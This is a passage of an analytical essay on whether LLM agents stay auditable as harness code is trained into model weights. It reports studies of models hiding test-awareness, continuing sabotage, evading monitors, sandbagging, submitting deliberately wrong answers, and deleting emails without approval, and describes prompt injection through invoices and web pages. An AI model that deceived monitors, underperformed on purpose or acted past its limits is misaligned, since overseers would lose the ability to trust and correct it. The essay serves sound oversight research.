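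Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to Christiano's post in its comments. At the time, he knew of no reasonable task where splitting the work among sub-processes beat a well-written prompt. He expected developers who wanted better agents to train them end to end in complicated environments. Planning would then move inside the model, and written reasoning would reflect it less and less. Another commenter pointed to Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, whose designers had shown that removing parts of the harness made it worse. Habryka replied that a company like OpenAI would get better agents through a lot of reinforcement learning and a little harness code.

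Christiano, by contrast, expected end-to-end training to add only a little. Written reasoning and tools already helped models, and he offered to bet that the gaps between a model's immediate answers, its answers after written reasoning and its answers with tools would widen.

Three years later, Habryka looks closer to right about training. OpenAI and Anthropic now train models to do what harness text used to do, and in Hebbar and colleagues' work on court cases, training brought more than a marginal gain after harness changes had stopped improving results. But Christiano was right that agents would keep reasoning in text and acting through tool calls that people can read. The elaborate decomposition mostly did not appear, as the simple loops that Rombaut found suggest.

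None of this refutes the claim that the shift is a loss. Habryka agreed that agents trained end to end would be hard to audit, and counted this among the worst ways for AI to develop. The dispute was over whether anyone would hold back from building them. If Habryka was right that no one would, the loss is real, but developers were always going to accept it.

The "bitter lesson" is a more general reason for the same worry. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave this name to a pattern across 70 years of AI research in which systems with human knowledge built in do well at first, then lose to general methods that use more computation. A hand-written harness is one such system. Cotton-Barratt raises the problem too, suggesting that optimization might turn the harness into something no person can follow, or that the parts of an agent might switch from English to a more efficient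 code.

The main reply is that readable designs can use more computation too. Language models can propose many harnesses that people can understand, and a search can pick the best. Lee and colleagues found a readable harness by searching, which gives this reply some support. But Cotton-Barratt also warned against intensive searches on a fixed set of tasks, because these can select for goal-directed behavior that the agent's messages never express. Lee and colleagues ran this kind of search, so their agent may be hard to understand even though its harness code is readable.

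Cotton-Barratt's other replies are proposals more than findings. Researchers could insist on transparency and accept a loss of efficiency, translate machine codes back into English, or have each system audited by a slightly weaker one, down to a level that people can follow. The loss of efficiency would depend on the task. If their procedures were as long as those of Dennis and colleagues, many companies would not pay to send them at every turn just to help an auditor.

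### Does the written text show the thinking?

The argument so far assumes that an agent's text governs its actions. Cotton-Barratt concedes that this assumption may fail in mixed systems. If an agent's overall drive comes from training, the agent may have incentives to misstate its thoughts, and its readable harness then deserves less trust. Nearly every agent in use today is a mixed system of this kind.

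Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini thought the harness would prevent this. Their first reason was that the model gets no information that its output drives an agent, so it has no reason to slant the output and no way to work out how. That was a fair description of Smallville, but it no longer holds. Codex sends its model a list of tools and writable folders, and OpenAI trained GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max specifically to work in Codex. Their second reason was that the weights stay fixed while the agent runs, so a long-term plan would have to sit in the agent's memory file, where people could read it. This reason is stronger, but a trained disposition needs no memory file, because the same weights can produce the same tendency at every step.

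Evidence against the premise already existed in 2023. Turpin and colleagues had given GPT‑3.5 and Claude 1.0 questions that hinted at one answer, and found that the models sometimes wrote out reasoning for that answer without mentioning the hint. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that a harness would not send biased prompts and that GPT‑4 had not shown the effect when they tried it. Their first point doesn't account for text that agents read from other people, such as a claimant's email, which can contain any hint its author likes.

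Researchers can now look for such omissions directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that translates a model's activations into English to check whether Claude Opus 4.6 registers that it is being tested. They took transcripts from 16 evaluations, translated the activations at 50 random points in each response, and counted a transcript as test-aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5 percent of transcripts were test-aware in 10 of the 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. In one scenario, Opus 4.6 declined a chance to blackmail an engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but its translated activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

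The 5 percent threshold is easy to reach. Among 50 ordinary Claude Code transcripts, the tool flagged two, or 4 percent, both about designing evaluations. One description is enough to flag a transcript, so an error in about one description per thousand would by itself flag 5 percent of transcripts. The supporting tests are more persuasive than the threshold. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues pushed the model's activations toward or away from "this is a test", the measure rose or fell as expected on all six evaluations they tried. The tool can also underestimate awareness. In the blackmail scenario, it found less than the model had expressed in writing. The researchers advise using the measure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how often the model believes it is in a test.

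A smaller experiment in the same work bears more directly on what governs an action. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the model's activations, odd answers became more common, so the unmentioned reward had been influencing the answer.

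In another case, researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict. An auditor could catch this from the trace alone, which contains both the tool's output and the model's answer.

Written reasoning does affect what a model does next, though. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a 2025 study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, edited the reasoning of OpenAI models. Covert rule-breaking became more common when they removed remarks about being tested and less common when they added them. In another example from the study, the reasoning was informative and the final answer was misleading, because the model listed all ten correct answers in its reasoning and then submitted only five of them, with two deliberately changed to wrong ones.

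### What the 2026 models changed

Newer models seem to leave more of their reasoning out of their text. In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview by giving it unfinished tasks in which an AI had already begun to sabotage research. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* reports that an early version continued the sabotage in 12 percent of cases and a later one in 7 percent, compared with 3 percent for Opus 4.6. In the few cases where the sabotage continued, Mythos Preview's reasoning did not match its actions 65 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for Opus 4.6, according to the blog monkfrom.earth. Anthropic also warned that the model can do much more reasoning in a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. Such reasoning leaves no text. *Claude Mythos Preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, reports that in about 29 percent of test sessions, the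 model's activations indicated that it was in a test, but its text did not mention one.

GPT‑6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, is also less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT‑5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Monitorability is how well a monitor, usually another model, can detect misbehavior from what a model writes and does. The overview states that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to underperform deliberately without being noticed, it succeeded. It could also sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. Forkast, a news site, gives the scores for control over written reasoning as 16.1 percent for Sol and 60.9 percent for Astra.

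In OpenAI's tests, watching Astra's actions as well as its reasoning did not fully make up for the thinner reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the company's description of three monitors: one sees only the model's reasoning, another sees only its actions and tool results, and the third sees everything. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* reports that even the monitor that saw everything did significantly worse on Astra than on Sol, the previous model, at most output lengths.

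OpenAI points out that most of the evidence comes from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text. It also considers Astra better aligned than Sol, because Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If those flags came from a monitor that relies on written reasoning, some of the improvement could come from the lower monitorability.

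### Is absorption the cause?

These findings seriously undermine the premise that an agent's text leaves out nothing important, but it is less clear that they support thick harnesses. Turpin and colleagues found unreported influences in 2023, before developers had moved much harness logic into weights. The tests on Opus 4.6 included plain exam question sets such as GPQA, where there is hardly any harness to remove, and the tool still picked up unspoken references to the benchmark. The model would presumably also recognize the benchmark if a thick harness sent the same question.

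Some evidence supports absorption. Researchers who tracked monitorability during the training of two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT‑5.1, found little change on average. But on tasks that the models could solve with less reasoning, the written reasoning grew shorter as training went on and monitorability fell, as one would expect if steps that used to appear as text were moving into the weights. Written reasoning was a harness technique at the time of ReAct, but developers now train models to do it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that the company's models learn through reinforcement learning to refine how they think before answering, so the text that overseers read is partly a product of the training they are worried about.

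Training errors are another plausible cause. *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic accidentally gave the scoring code access to the model's written reasoning in about 8 percent of reinforcement learning cases while training Mythos Preview. A model trained this way can learn to write reasoning that scores well, regardless of its harness. Anthropic does not know how large the effect was.

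Astra uses an unusual architecture, the looped transformer, which runs its activations through the same layers several times before producing a token, so it does more of its work without writing it out. The experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) feared that other companies would copy this design and take it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily blame it for Astra's lower monitorability. Gizmodo notes that OpenAI's own researchers co-wrote a paper in 2025 calling written reasoning a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor agents.

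Separating these causes would take an experiment that nobody seems to have run. Researchers would give one model a procedure through its harness, train the same procedure into a copy, plant the same violations in both, and compare which ones a monitor catches. Dennis and colleagues had almost the right pair in their travel experiment, but they graded how well each version served the customer, not whether its text accurately explained its choices.

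Until someone does this, the argument is stronger about an agent's structure than about its reasoning. Reading an agent's reasoning was never as safe as its supporters hoped in 2023, and a thicker harness would not have fixed that. But a harness can limit the damage from reasoning the agent doesn't write out. Hidden reasoning could lead the orchestrated insurance agent to pick a bad branch or write a misleading message, but it couldn't make the harness skip a step that the flowchart requires.

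## The case that access to the weights makes up for the loss

A harness can stop an agent from skipping a step, but much of an agent's behavior was never written into its harness. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are hopeful about that part. In their essay *AI is easy to control* (November 28, 2023), they put the risk that AI wipes out humanity at about 1 percent, partly because they consider neural networks "white boxes", meaning that developers can read and change everything inside them. Belrose, who led interpretability research at the nonprofit EleutherAI, had made the same argument two months earlier in *AI pause will likely backfire*. If full access to the weights is as useful as they think, training a rule into an agent might make oversight only slightly harder, or even easier.

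### What full access allows

Belrose compares training an AI with raising a child. Parents can't see which of a child's neurons are firing or how strongly they connect. Brain scans pick up only coarse traces of activity, and electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Parents therefore rely on example, reward and punishment, and children sometimes do the opposite of what they're told. But a neural network is a computer program, so its developers can read and change any weight or activation.

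Gradient descent, the standard training method, depends on this access. The developer chooses a loss *L*, a number that gets lower as the model does better on a set of examples, and then repeats one step many times:

θ ← θ − η∇*L*(θ)

Here θ stands for all the weights and η for a small step size. The gradient, ∇*L*(θ), is a list showing, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. An algorithm called backpropagation computes the whole list at once, using about as much computation as running the model a few times. Nobody can do anything comparable to a brain. Without backpropagation, a developer would have to nudge the weights one by one and rerun the model each time, which would take eight billion runs per step for the eight-billion-parameter insurance model.

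Belrose also calls gradient descent "almost impossible to trick", because the gradient calculation includes everything the model computes on the way to its output. Training also tends to favor the simplest solution that scores well. A secret plan to harm people doesn't improve the score, so training should repurpose the parts of the model that produce it for something that does.

Pope adds that AIs make unusually good experimental subjects. Researchers can restore a model to its exact earlier state, change one thing and run the test again without the model remembering the first attempt.

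### Control and understanding

When a critic objected that research on interpretability, which tries to show what a model has learned, was moving slowly, Pope replied that the argument had almost nothing to do with it. Pope's point was that adjusting a system's insides directly gives better control than working from outside, even if the person doing it has no idea how the system works. Belrose likewise thought that gradient descent was enough for good-enough alignment, and treated interpretability as a bonus.

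The control claim is that developers with full access can train a model to behave as they want. The understanding claim is that people with full access can find out what the model will do and why. An auditor needs understanding, but most of Belrose and Pope's arguments are about control.

| What full access allows | Support for control | Support for understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent adjusts every weight toward a better score | Strong | None by itself |
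| Anyone with the file can read every weight and record every activation | Necessary for training | Raw data, without an interpretation |
| Training tends to remove machinery that doesn't help the score | Some, for faults that show up in training | Indirect, as a reason to expect fewer faults |
| Testers can reset the model and repeat an experiment | Strong | Some, though most such tests don't need the weights |
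| Researchers can change activations and watch what happens | Moderate | Strong, if they know which activations to change |

Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, thinks the terms "black box" and "white box" cause much of the trouble. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023), he proposes dropping them and stating two facts that everyone should accept. The first is that if a language model reliably answers "apple" to some prompt, it might take decades to explain satisfactorily why it didn't answer "banana". By contrast, an airplane's designers could explain an odd tilt fairly quickly, and the Linux kernel's maintainers could often explain its behavior in minutes. The second fact is that developers can view all of a model's weights and activations and run gradient descent on them, which nobody can do with even a mouse's brain. Byrnes doesn't think either fact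 alone should make anyone optimistic or pessimistic.

Byrnes and Belrose had already argued about this under the earlier essay. Belrose said that being able to adjust a network by gradient descent was a big part of the white box argument. Byrnes replied that being easy to adjust has little to do with being a white box. Byrnes's examples were a box that has many knobs on the outside but hides its workings, and an old thermostat with a broken dial that does only one thing but takes 30 seconds to explain. Belrose was defending the control claim, but largely conceded that an auditor gets less from a "white box" than the phrase suggests.

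The two claims also depend on each other. Belrose describes alignment as a feedback loop in which people evaluate a system's behavior, choose a correction and apply it. Gradient descent is extremely good at applying corrections, but an auditor still has to evaluate the behavior first.

The insurer's model might, for instance, learn the injury rule instead of the limit. If every claim above $10,000 in the training conversations involves an injury and no smaller claim does, both rules have the same loss, so the training score doesn't favor the right one. A preference for simplicity may not help either, because spotting an injury could well be simpler than comparing two numbers. The developer can add large claims without injuries and retrain the model in under an hour, by Dennis and colleagues' estimate, but only once someone notices the problem.

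### What absorption does to coverage

Gradient descent ordinarily works only within the model. A harness check such as `amount > 10000` changes from false to true at one point and is constant everywhere else, so it gives backpropagation no useful gradient. Tools and memory files also block gradients, because they exchange only text with the model. Reinforcement learning gets around this by scoring the whole run, but it still changes only the weights. Interpretability tools are also limited to the model, because a procedure that the harness keeps in a Python file has no weights or activations to inspect.

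Byrnes objected that the essay's arguments would not apply to AI systems trained very differently from language models. Belrose replied in the comments on Byrnes's post that they would hold for a wide range of systems, provided that developers align them with white-box optimization and don't rely on incentives or prompt engineering. The strongest part of the argument therefore doesn't cover an agent that gets its procedure from prompts and code. Belrose added that even with prompt engineering alone, people would be better placed with AI than with other humans, because they could run many controlled experiments. This is probably true, but an auditor can run those experiments without reading the weights.

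In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith discusses three ways to make AI more transparent. The most drastic is to replace today's machine learning with a more transparent kind of AI. The second, open agency, is to build more transparent agents out of parts that remain black boxes. The third, interpretability, is to make the parts themselves less opaque. When developers train harness logic into a model, they give up the transparency of open agency for that logic, but auditors can study it with interpretability. White-box methods then cover more of the agent, and if good interpretability tools are eventually developed, an auditor could use them to study its planning, rules and choice of tools in one place. But anyone who reads code could already check that logic when it was in the harness.

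Whether the auditor can use the wider coverage depends on who owns the weights. An insurer that trains its own small model, as Dennis and colleagues did, can give the auditor the weights. If it rents a large model from another company, it can usually show an auditor only its harness. Replacing the rented model with its own would then increase access, because the auditor could not inspect the rented model at all. Absorption inside a commercial model reduces access. When Anthropic trains its models to do without part of Claude Code's prompt, that part moves from text that outsiders have compared line by line into weights that they can't open. Bau Lab's *AI Action Plan RFI* criticizes the major AI companies for controlling access to models whose internals are a mystery even to experts.

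### The approval rule

If the insurer's $10,000 limit is in the code, the auditor can read it there and doesn't need white-box tools, which can't find it in the model. The tools might still help the auditor understand how the model responds to the limit. If the company trains its model inside the harness and rewards it for closing claims quickly, training can't change the limit, but it can teach the model to request two payments of $6,000 instead of one of $12,000. The auditor can find this loophole by reading the code. Activations might show whether the model split a bill to avoid the limit or because the repair shop had sent two invoices.

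If the limit is an instruction in the prompt, the auditor can read it and use white-box access to examine how the model responds to it. The auditor could alter the activations that represent the amount, so that the model treats a $14,000 claim as a $4,000 one, and check whether it still asks for approval. If it no longer does, that would be good evidence that the amount matters to the decision.

The agent may also keep a memory file, where it might write that a supervisor has approved all future bills from a certain repair shop. That note could then override the instruction. An auditor would find the note by opening the file, not by examining the weights, and retraining the model would not delete it.

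When the limit is a trained disposition, white-box methods can reach all of it. The optimist also has a fair point about control, because a trained rule could serve the company's purpose better than the code does. With the right examples, the model could learn that 9,500 pounds sterling is over the limit and that two bills for one repair count as a single payment. A programmer could write those cases into the harness too, but would have to think of each one.

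To tell whether a model asks for approval because a claim is large or because it involves an injury, an auditor with access to the weights could change how the model represents the injury and see whether it still asks. Testing the model on a $14,000 claim for a flooded kitchen would answer the same question without special tools. Access to the weights is most valuable when the auditor hasn't thought of injuries at all. A tool that listed what influences the decision to ask could then suggest the right test, whereas five hundred ordinary traces might not. Reviewing harness code is easier because the condition mentions only the amount, so the reviewer doesn't have to think of injuries.

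### What training may leave behind

Critics of the control claim mainly worry that training can reward the wrong thing without anyone noticing. Samin, in *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), argues that gradient descent improves a model's ability to score well, whatever the model's goals are. A model with a goal unrelated to human interests would score well if it understood that doing so was necessary to achieve that goal, so training would not penalize the hidden goal. Samin adds that being able to read and write the weights and activations does not let people control what an AI thinks about.

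Sam Marks gives a more everyday version in the comments on Byrnes's post. During training, people press a thumbs-up button when they are happy with an answer, so button presses and happiness always occur together. Marks doesn't find it obvious which of the two a model would learn to care about if it knew the button existed. The insurer's injury claims have the same structure. Marks does agree, however, with Belrose and Pope that gradient descent probably makes it harder for a model to sustain thinking that doesn't help it earn reward.

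Byrnes points out that a person can hold a secret desire for years without the brain's reward system erasing it. Belrose finds the comparison confusing and asks why anyone would expect that system to overwrite all secret desires. The exchange doesn't go much further, and it matters more for forecasts of catastrophe than for the insurer. In an ordinary audit, gradient descent will tend to remove a fault that shows up in the training score, but full access to the weights gives the developer no warning of a fault that doesn't.

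In the same reply, Belrose says people can also control an AI by cutting its reasoning short, rolling it back to an earlier state or making it explain itself in ordinary language. In an agent, harness code does the stopping and the rolling back, so part of the case for optimism depends on the harness staying in place. The explanations are text and can omit the real reason for a behavior, as when Opus 4.6 gave even numbers because of a reward that it never mentioned.

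Byrnes also argues that experiments lose some of their value if an AI keeps learning while it works, since the system that people tested is no longer the one in use. Belrose would let the AI learn during the experiments and see what happens after a while in different settings. Agents with fixed weights already have a version of this problem. A test that starts with an empty memory file is weak evidence of how an agent will behave with six months of notes. An auditor could follow Belrose's advice by testing with realistic memory files, but that requires someone to examine the harness.

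### Whether understanding will come in time

Having a model's weights is far from understanding them. In the earlier argument with Belrose, Byrnes compared a model to a computer program with a billion unlabeled parameters and no documentation. People can analyze such a program, but in 2023 alignment researchers were spending weeks or months analyzing tiny parts of models that were already two generations old.

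The personal essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* has a good reply to the more extreme version of this objection. People may still be able to understand the program inside a neural network even though nobody wrote it. Engineers without a program's source code use decompilers to reconstruct readable code from the finished program, and interpretability researchers have recovered fragments of a network's program in a similar way. They have traced how a small circuit copies and continues a pattern, and how a large model chooses a rhyme several words before it writes one. They can also make crude changes, such as editing a stored fact. These results show that some understanding is possible, but an auditor who has to rule out a second route to the payment tool would need much more.

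Opinions differ widely on how long that will take. Kaj Sotala, replying to Byrnes's "decades", expected a fairly rigorous theory and toolkit for such questions in less than one decade, provided that developers don't keep switching to designs that work by entirely different mechanisms and make the earlier research irrelevant. OpenAI's looped transformer may be a mild case of this. Another critic of the essay worried that researchers who begin to understand networks will probably see how to make them more capable before they see how to make them safe, and would then have to study the improved designs all over again.

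In their essay, Belrose and Pope respond to problems of pace by arguing that each generation of controllable AIs can help control the next. Ryan Greenblatt accepts this if each generation can ensure that the next is truly aligned. If people can only keep each generation from causing a catastrophe, through safeguards such as monitoring and auditing, it is not clear that the argument holds. Auditors might similarly hope that AI systems will do the interpretability work, but someone would have to check those systems too.

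Goodfire, which builds interpretability tools, expects in *On Optimism for Interpretability* that sufficient progress will let people test for scheming and for written reasoning that misrepresents a model's thinking, both of which are hard to monitor without white-box methods. The essay also describes "model diffing", a comparison of two models meant to reveal what changed even when nobody knows what to look for, much as programmers compare two versions of a file. The insurer's auditor lacks such a comparison when the company retrains its agent. But Goodfire's expectation depends on sufficient progress, and its *Intentional Design*, which proposes using interpretability to guide training, says the work is only at its beginning.

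Guiding training in this way would combine control with understanding, but it could also make the auditor's tools unreliable. Suppose the insurer has a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations and predicts whether the model is about to evade the approval limit. If the company adds the probe's output to the training loss, gradient descent will change the weights in whatever way lowers that output. The model might stop evading the limit, or it might keep evading it in a way the probe can't detect. Researchers have been arguing about such training through 2026, and even a post that favors it is titled *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*.

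### What the tools would have to do

Interpretability tools could be very useful without making up for the loss. Most agents have always relied heavily on their models, and better tools would improve oversight of that part whether or not the harness shrinks. That improvement therefore doesn't count as a benefit of absorption. A fair comparison considers only the logic that moves from the harness into the model, and how well auditors can check it before and after the move.

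Suppose ten rules move from code into weights. If a reviewer could correctly work out nine from the code, and white-box tools can recover three from the weights, the auditor can identify six fewer rules after the move. In general, moving a rule helps the audit only if the tools are more likely to recover it from the weights than a reviewer was to understand it in the code. The exception is a move that also gives the auditor access to weights that were closed before.

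For the optimist's claim about auditing to hold, several things would have to be true:

- The tools find rules that nobody told the auditor to look for. Confirming a suspicion about injury claims is much easier than coming up with it.
- What they report actually drives the agent's behavior, so that changing it inside the model changes what the agent does.
- They are precise enough to predict unseen cases. "The model cares about large amounts" would not tell the insurer what happens at $9,900, or when a claimant writes that the supervisor has already agreed.
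- People know how often the tools miss something, which researchers can measure by planting faults in models for others to find. Otherwise an auditor who finds no second route to the payment tool can't conclude that there is none.
- The tools still work after the model is retrained, and quickly enough to keep up with new versions.
- The auditor can use them on the exact weights in service, and the developer hasn't trained the model against them.

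## The case for relying on enforced limits and records

On a third view, an auditor can audit an agent without reading its thinking, provided that harness code limits what the agent can do and keeps a complete record of what it did. The auditor checks the limits and the record instead. On this view, absorption matters little for auditing as long as permissions, approvals and logs stay in code. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) sets out in detail what such a record would have to contain.

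### Why permissions should stay in code

McAteer expects models to absorb memory, tool choice and the coordination of several agents next, but not permissions. McAteer says that a model dissolves permissions by absorbing them but doesn't explain why, though the reasoning is easy to infer.

A permission matters most when the model requests something it shouldn't. Suppose the insurer trains its agent to ask before large payments and then deletes the check on `pay_claim`. The same weights now determine both the payment and whether it needs approval. An email that leads the model to pay $14,000 to a stranger can also lead it to treat the payment as approved by a supervisor. The check would have blocked the payment unless a supervisor had actually approved it.

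The insurer simply benefits when a model gets better at other harness functions, such as summarizing its own history. But if the model gets better at respecting limits, the insurer still has to know how reliable it is before deleting the check, and the audit was supposed to measure that reliability. The insurer can also train the model to ask and keep the check for the times it doesn't.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared a written rules file with a gate, which was a model-free filter between coding agents and a mock web service. Three agents faced temptations such as a powerful access token left in a file, or a planted instruction to send their own token elsewhere. Behind the gate, they attempted something forbidden in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. In 45 runs with no gate and a neutral file instead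 of the rules file, the same kinds of request reached the service 7 times. The gate's perfect score is unsurprising, because Dhuri had given it a table of the forbidden requests. Because of a script error, the rules file never ran without the gate, so these tests don't show how well it would have worked alone.

The study does show that agents can interpret the same sentence very differently. The file required a special key for any payment call or similar request that might run twice. Codex added this requirement to parts of the program that the tasks had not mentioned, and its score on hidden tests fell from 99.0 to 67.7 percent. The other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points.

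### Rules with no control behind them

Shah and Kathrotia cite Yan's (2026) finding, in *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, that 84 to 96 percent of the security rules in instruction files had no matching control. Yan collected 481 public instruction files for Claude Code and searched them for words such as "must" and "never", which produced 4,661 candidate rules. A language model marked 870 of them as security rules and found a matching built-in control for 16.6 percent. Two security practitioners then labeled a sample of 180 candidates. When they required a control to cover the whole rule, the estimate fell to 4.4 percent.

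A permission setting can enforce a rule against running `rails credentials` by blocking that command. The built-in controls can't enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens" because they can't inspect what the agent is committing. Rules about authorization and approval were among the least covered, at 6.9 percent, although the model sorted rules into categories only moderately well.

Yan counted only controls that a developer can switch on without writing code, and did not check whether teams enforced their rules in some other way, so the figure does not show that 84 to 96 percent of rules go unenforced. The insurer's approval rule would count as having no match, even though one line of code enforces it. The study does show that most written rules need extra code, and that developers get no sign of whether anyone has written it. The default settings of agent frameworks also leave some rules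 unenforced. Shah and Kathrotia mention an audit of three frameworks that all control which tools a model can use, but none checks the values in each call by default, such as the amount that the $10,000 limit applies to.

### Recording what moves through the harness

Shah and Kathrotia argue that many failures happen between the prompts and tool calls that a conventional trace lists, when the harness moves information from one place to another. They distinguish four stores:

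- The working context is the current prompt, together with a cache of intermediate results that the model's server keeps so that it doesn't have to process the same text again.
- Session history is the full transcript of one run, which the harness keeps outside the prompt.
- Persistent memory holds notes that carry over between runs.
- The environment is whatever the agent acts on, such as the insurer's payment system.

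The harness stores approvals and the audit log separately, where the agent can't change them. Eight kinds of transfer move information between the stores or pass work to another agent. The table gives an invented example of a failure at the insurer for each kind.

| Transfer | Possible failure | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: outside text enters the prompt | An invoice contains instructions to the agent | Source, trust label and hash of the text |
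| Context assembly: rules and memories enter the prompt | An outdated note about a claimant returns | Hashes of rules and memories, and the control behind each rule |
| Compaction: a summary replaces older turns | The summary omits a supervisor's refusal | Constraints and identifiers before and after |
| Memory write: content becomes a lasting note | The agent saves the invoice's instructions | Source and writer of the note |
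| Consolidation: software merges notes | "The shop says a supervisor agreed" becomes "a supervisor agreed" | Sources of the merged note, and notes it replaced |
| Action: a tool call changes the environment | The agent pays twice on one approval | Tool, arguments, time, approval and number of uses |
| Rollback: the harness restores an earlier state | The server's cache keeps the canceled steps | Matching identifiers for the restored state and the cache |
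| Delegation: another agent takes over a task | The second agent gets payment rights it doesn't need | Task, permissions and results |

A transfer can fail by letting in unchecked content, losing something while rewriting it, or restoring an earlier state incompletely. Shah and Kathrotia cite evidence for each. In one study, a web agent read a single manipulated product page, saved its instructions and later recalled them on other websites. In another, consolidation kept claims but dropped the limits on their source's authority in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. In a third, leftover cache contents changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases even though the canceled text was no longer in the request, so an auditor who read only the prompts in those 25 cases would have found nothing wrong.

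The harness writes one record per transfer and links the records in a hash chain:

*h*ᵢ = *H*(record *i*, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

*H* is a function that turns any data into a short code, and *h*ᵢ₋₁ is the code of the previous record. If someone later changes a $14,000 payment to $9,000 in the log, that record's code no longer matches, and neither do the codes of the records after it. The records average 524 bytes, and the checks that need no model take well under a millisecond.

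Shah and Kathrotia assume that an attacker controls what the agent reads but can't alter the harness. They don't consider an operator who can rewrite the log. This is a serious omission for an outside audit, because the operator is often the company being audited. An insurer with full control of its log could change a payment and recompute every later code. To prevent this, it would have to deposit the latest code regularly with someone else. One system they describe can publish such codes on a public ledger.

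### Constraints lost in compaction

The best-documented loss occurs in compaction, when the harness replaces the agent's history with a summary. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told an agent to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until the user said so. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, a scripted message asked it to continue, and it deleted emails without approval in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those, the summary had left out the instruction to wait for approval.

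They then inserted constraints into long histories from chats, tool use and online research, and found that compactors kept 17 percent of them on average. Two simple methods kept almost nothing, while GPT‑5.4‑mini kept between 6.7 and 98 percent depending on the setting, so the average is a poor guide to any particular agent. For constraints already present in real coding tasks, no method kept more than 28.6 percent.

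Retention rose above 90 percent when a small model copied constraints from the user's messages into a separate list and the harness attached it to each summary. Shah and Kathrotia build on this with a harness that would compare the list with every new summary and block or repair any summary that omits a constraint.

But an agent can still disobey a constraint that survives as text. When Wang and colleagues repeated the constraint after compaction, the agent deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. The insurer's $10,000 check avoids this problem because it is in code, which compaction can't change. A supervisor may refuse a particular payment during a run, so the harness would have to save that refusal with the approvals and enforce it from that record.

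### Testing the records

Shah and Kathrotia built a small harness that writes these records and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half had no faults, and the other 120 contained six kinds of planted fault, 20 of each: instructions with a forged source, constraints dropped during compaction, notes stripped of their source's authority, approvals reused after a rollback, leftover cache contents, and a second agent violating its permissions or data labels. They compared their records with a log of standard lifecycle events in the OpenTelemetry format and with a log of tool calls alone.

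| Log | Faults detected | False alarms | Faults traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifecycle events | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by code | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, checked by code and a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The lifecycle log held no lasting record of approvals, so it raised false alarms about legitimate privileged actions. The code checks missed ten faults, and in each one a summary had dropped a constraint without dropping any identifier. Without the links that show where content came from, the share of faults traced to the right step fell from 98.3 to 48.3 percent. Without the approval and cache identifiers, it fell to 65.0 percent.

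These results show that the extra fields are useful, but the test favored them heavily because Shah and Kathrotia chose the faults, the fields and the checks. A log without cache identifiers, for example, has little chance of revealing a cache fault. The test didn't measure how common such faults are in working agents, or how well the records would reveal a fault that nobody had designed a check for.

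Finding the faulty step in an ordinary trace is much harder. Shah and Kathrotia cite a success rate of 14.2 percent from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). For that study, three experts marked the decisive step in 184 failures of multi-agent systems, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. The experts were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their labels. GPT‑4o achieved the 14.2 percent by reading each log step by step. Reading the whole log at once identified the responsible agent in 53.5 percent of cases but did worse than chance at finding the step. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method Zhang and colleagues tried had a success rate close to zero.

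That result is now out of date. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found the exact step in up to 52.7 percent of the same failures, and in up to 80.3 percent of a newer set built by planting errors. Its method has a model work out which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces the failure back along those links. In one case, an agent retrieved a correct film ranking at step 12, another misread it at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The method picked step 16. Newer models explain only part of the gain, because the same models found the exact step in only 22 to 27 percent of cases when reading step by step.

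Their method has to infer the links from the text, whereas Shah and Kathrotia's harness would record them. This is a good reason to expect better records to help, although the 98.3 percent result comes from a much more artificial test than the 52.7 percent result.

### What a record proves about a payment

Suppose the insurer's agent pays a repair shop $14,000. A complete, intact log can show who approved the payment and when, whether the approval came before the money left, and where the agent got the account number. This is enough to determine whether the insurer followed its rule.

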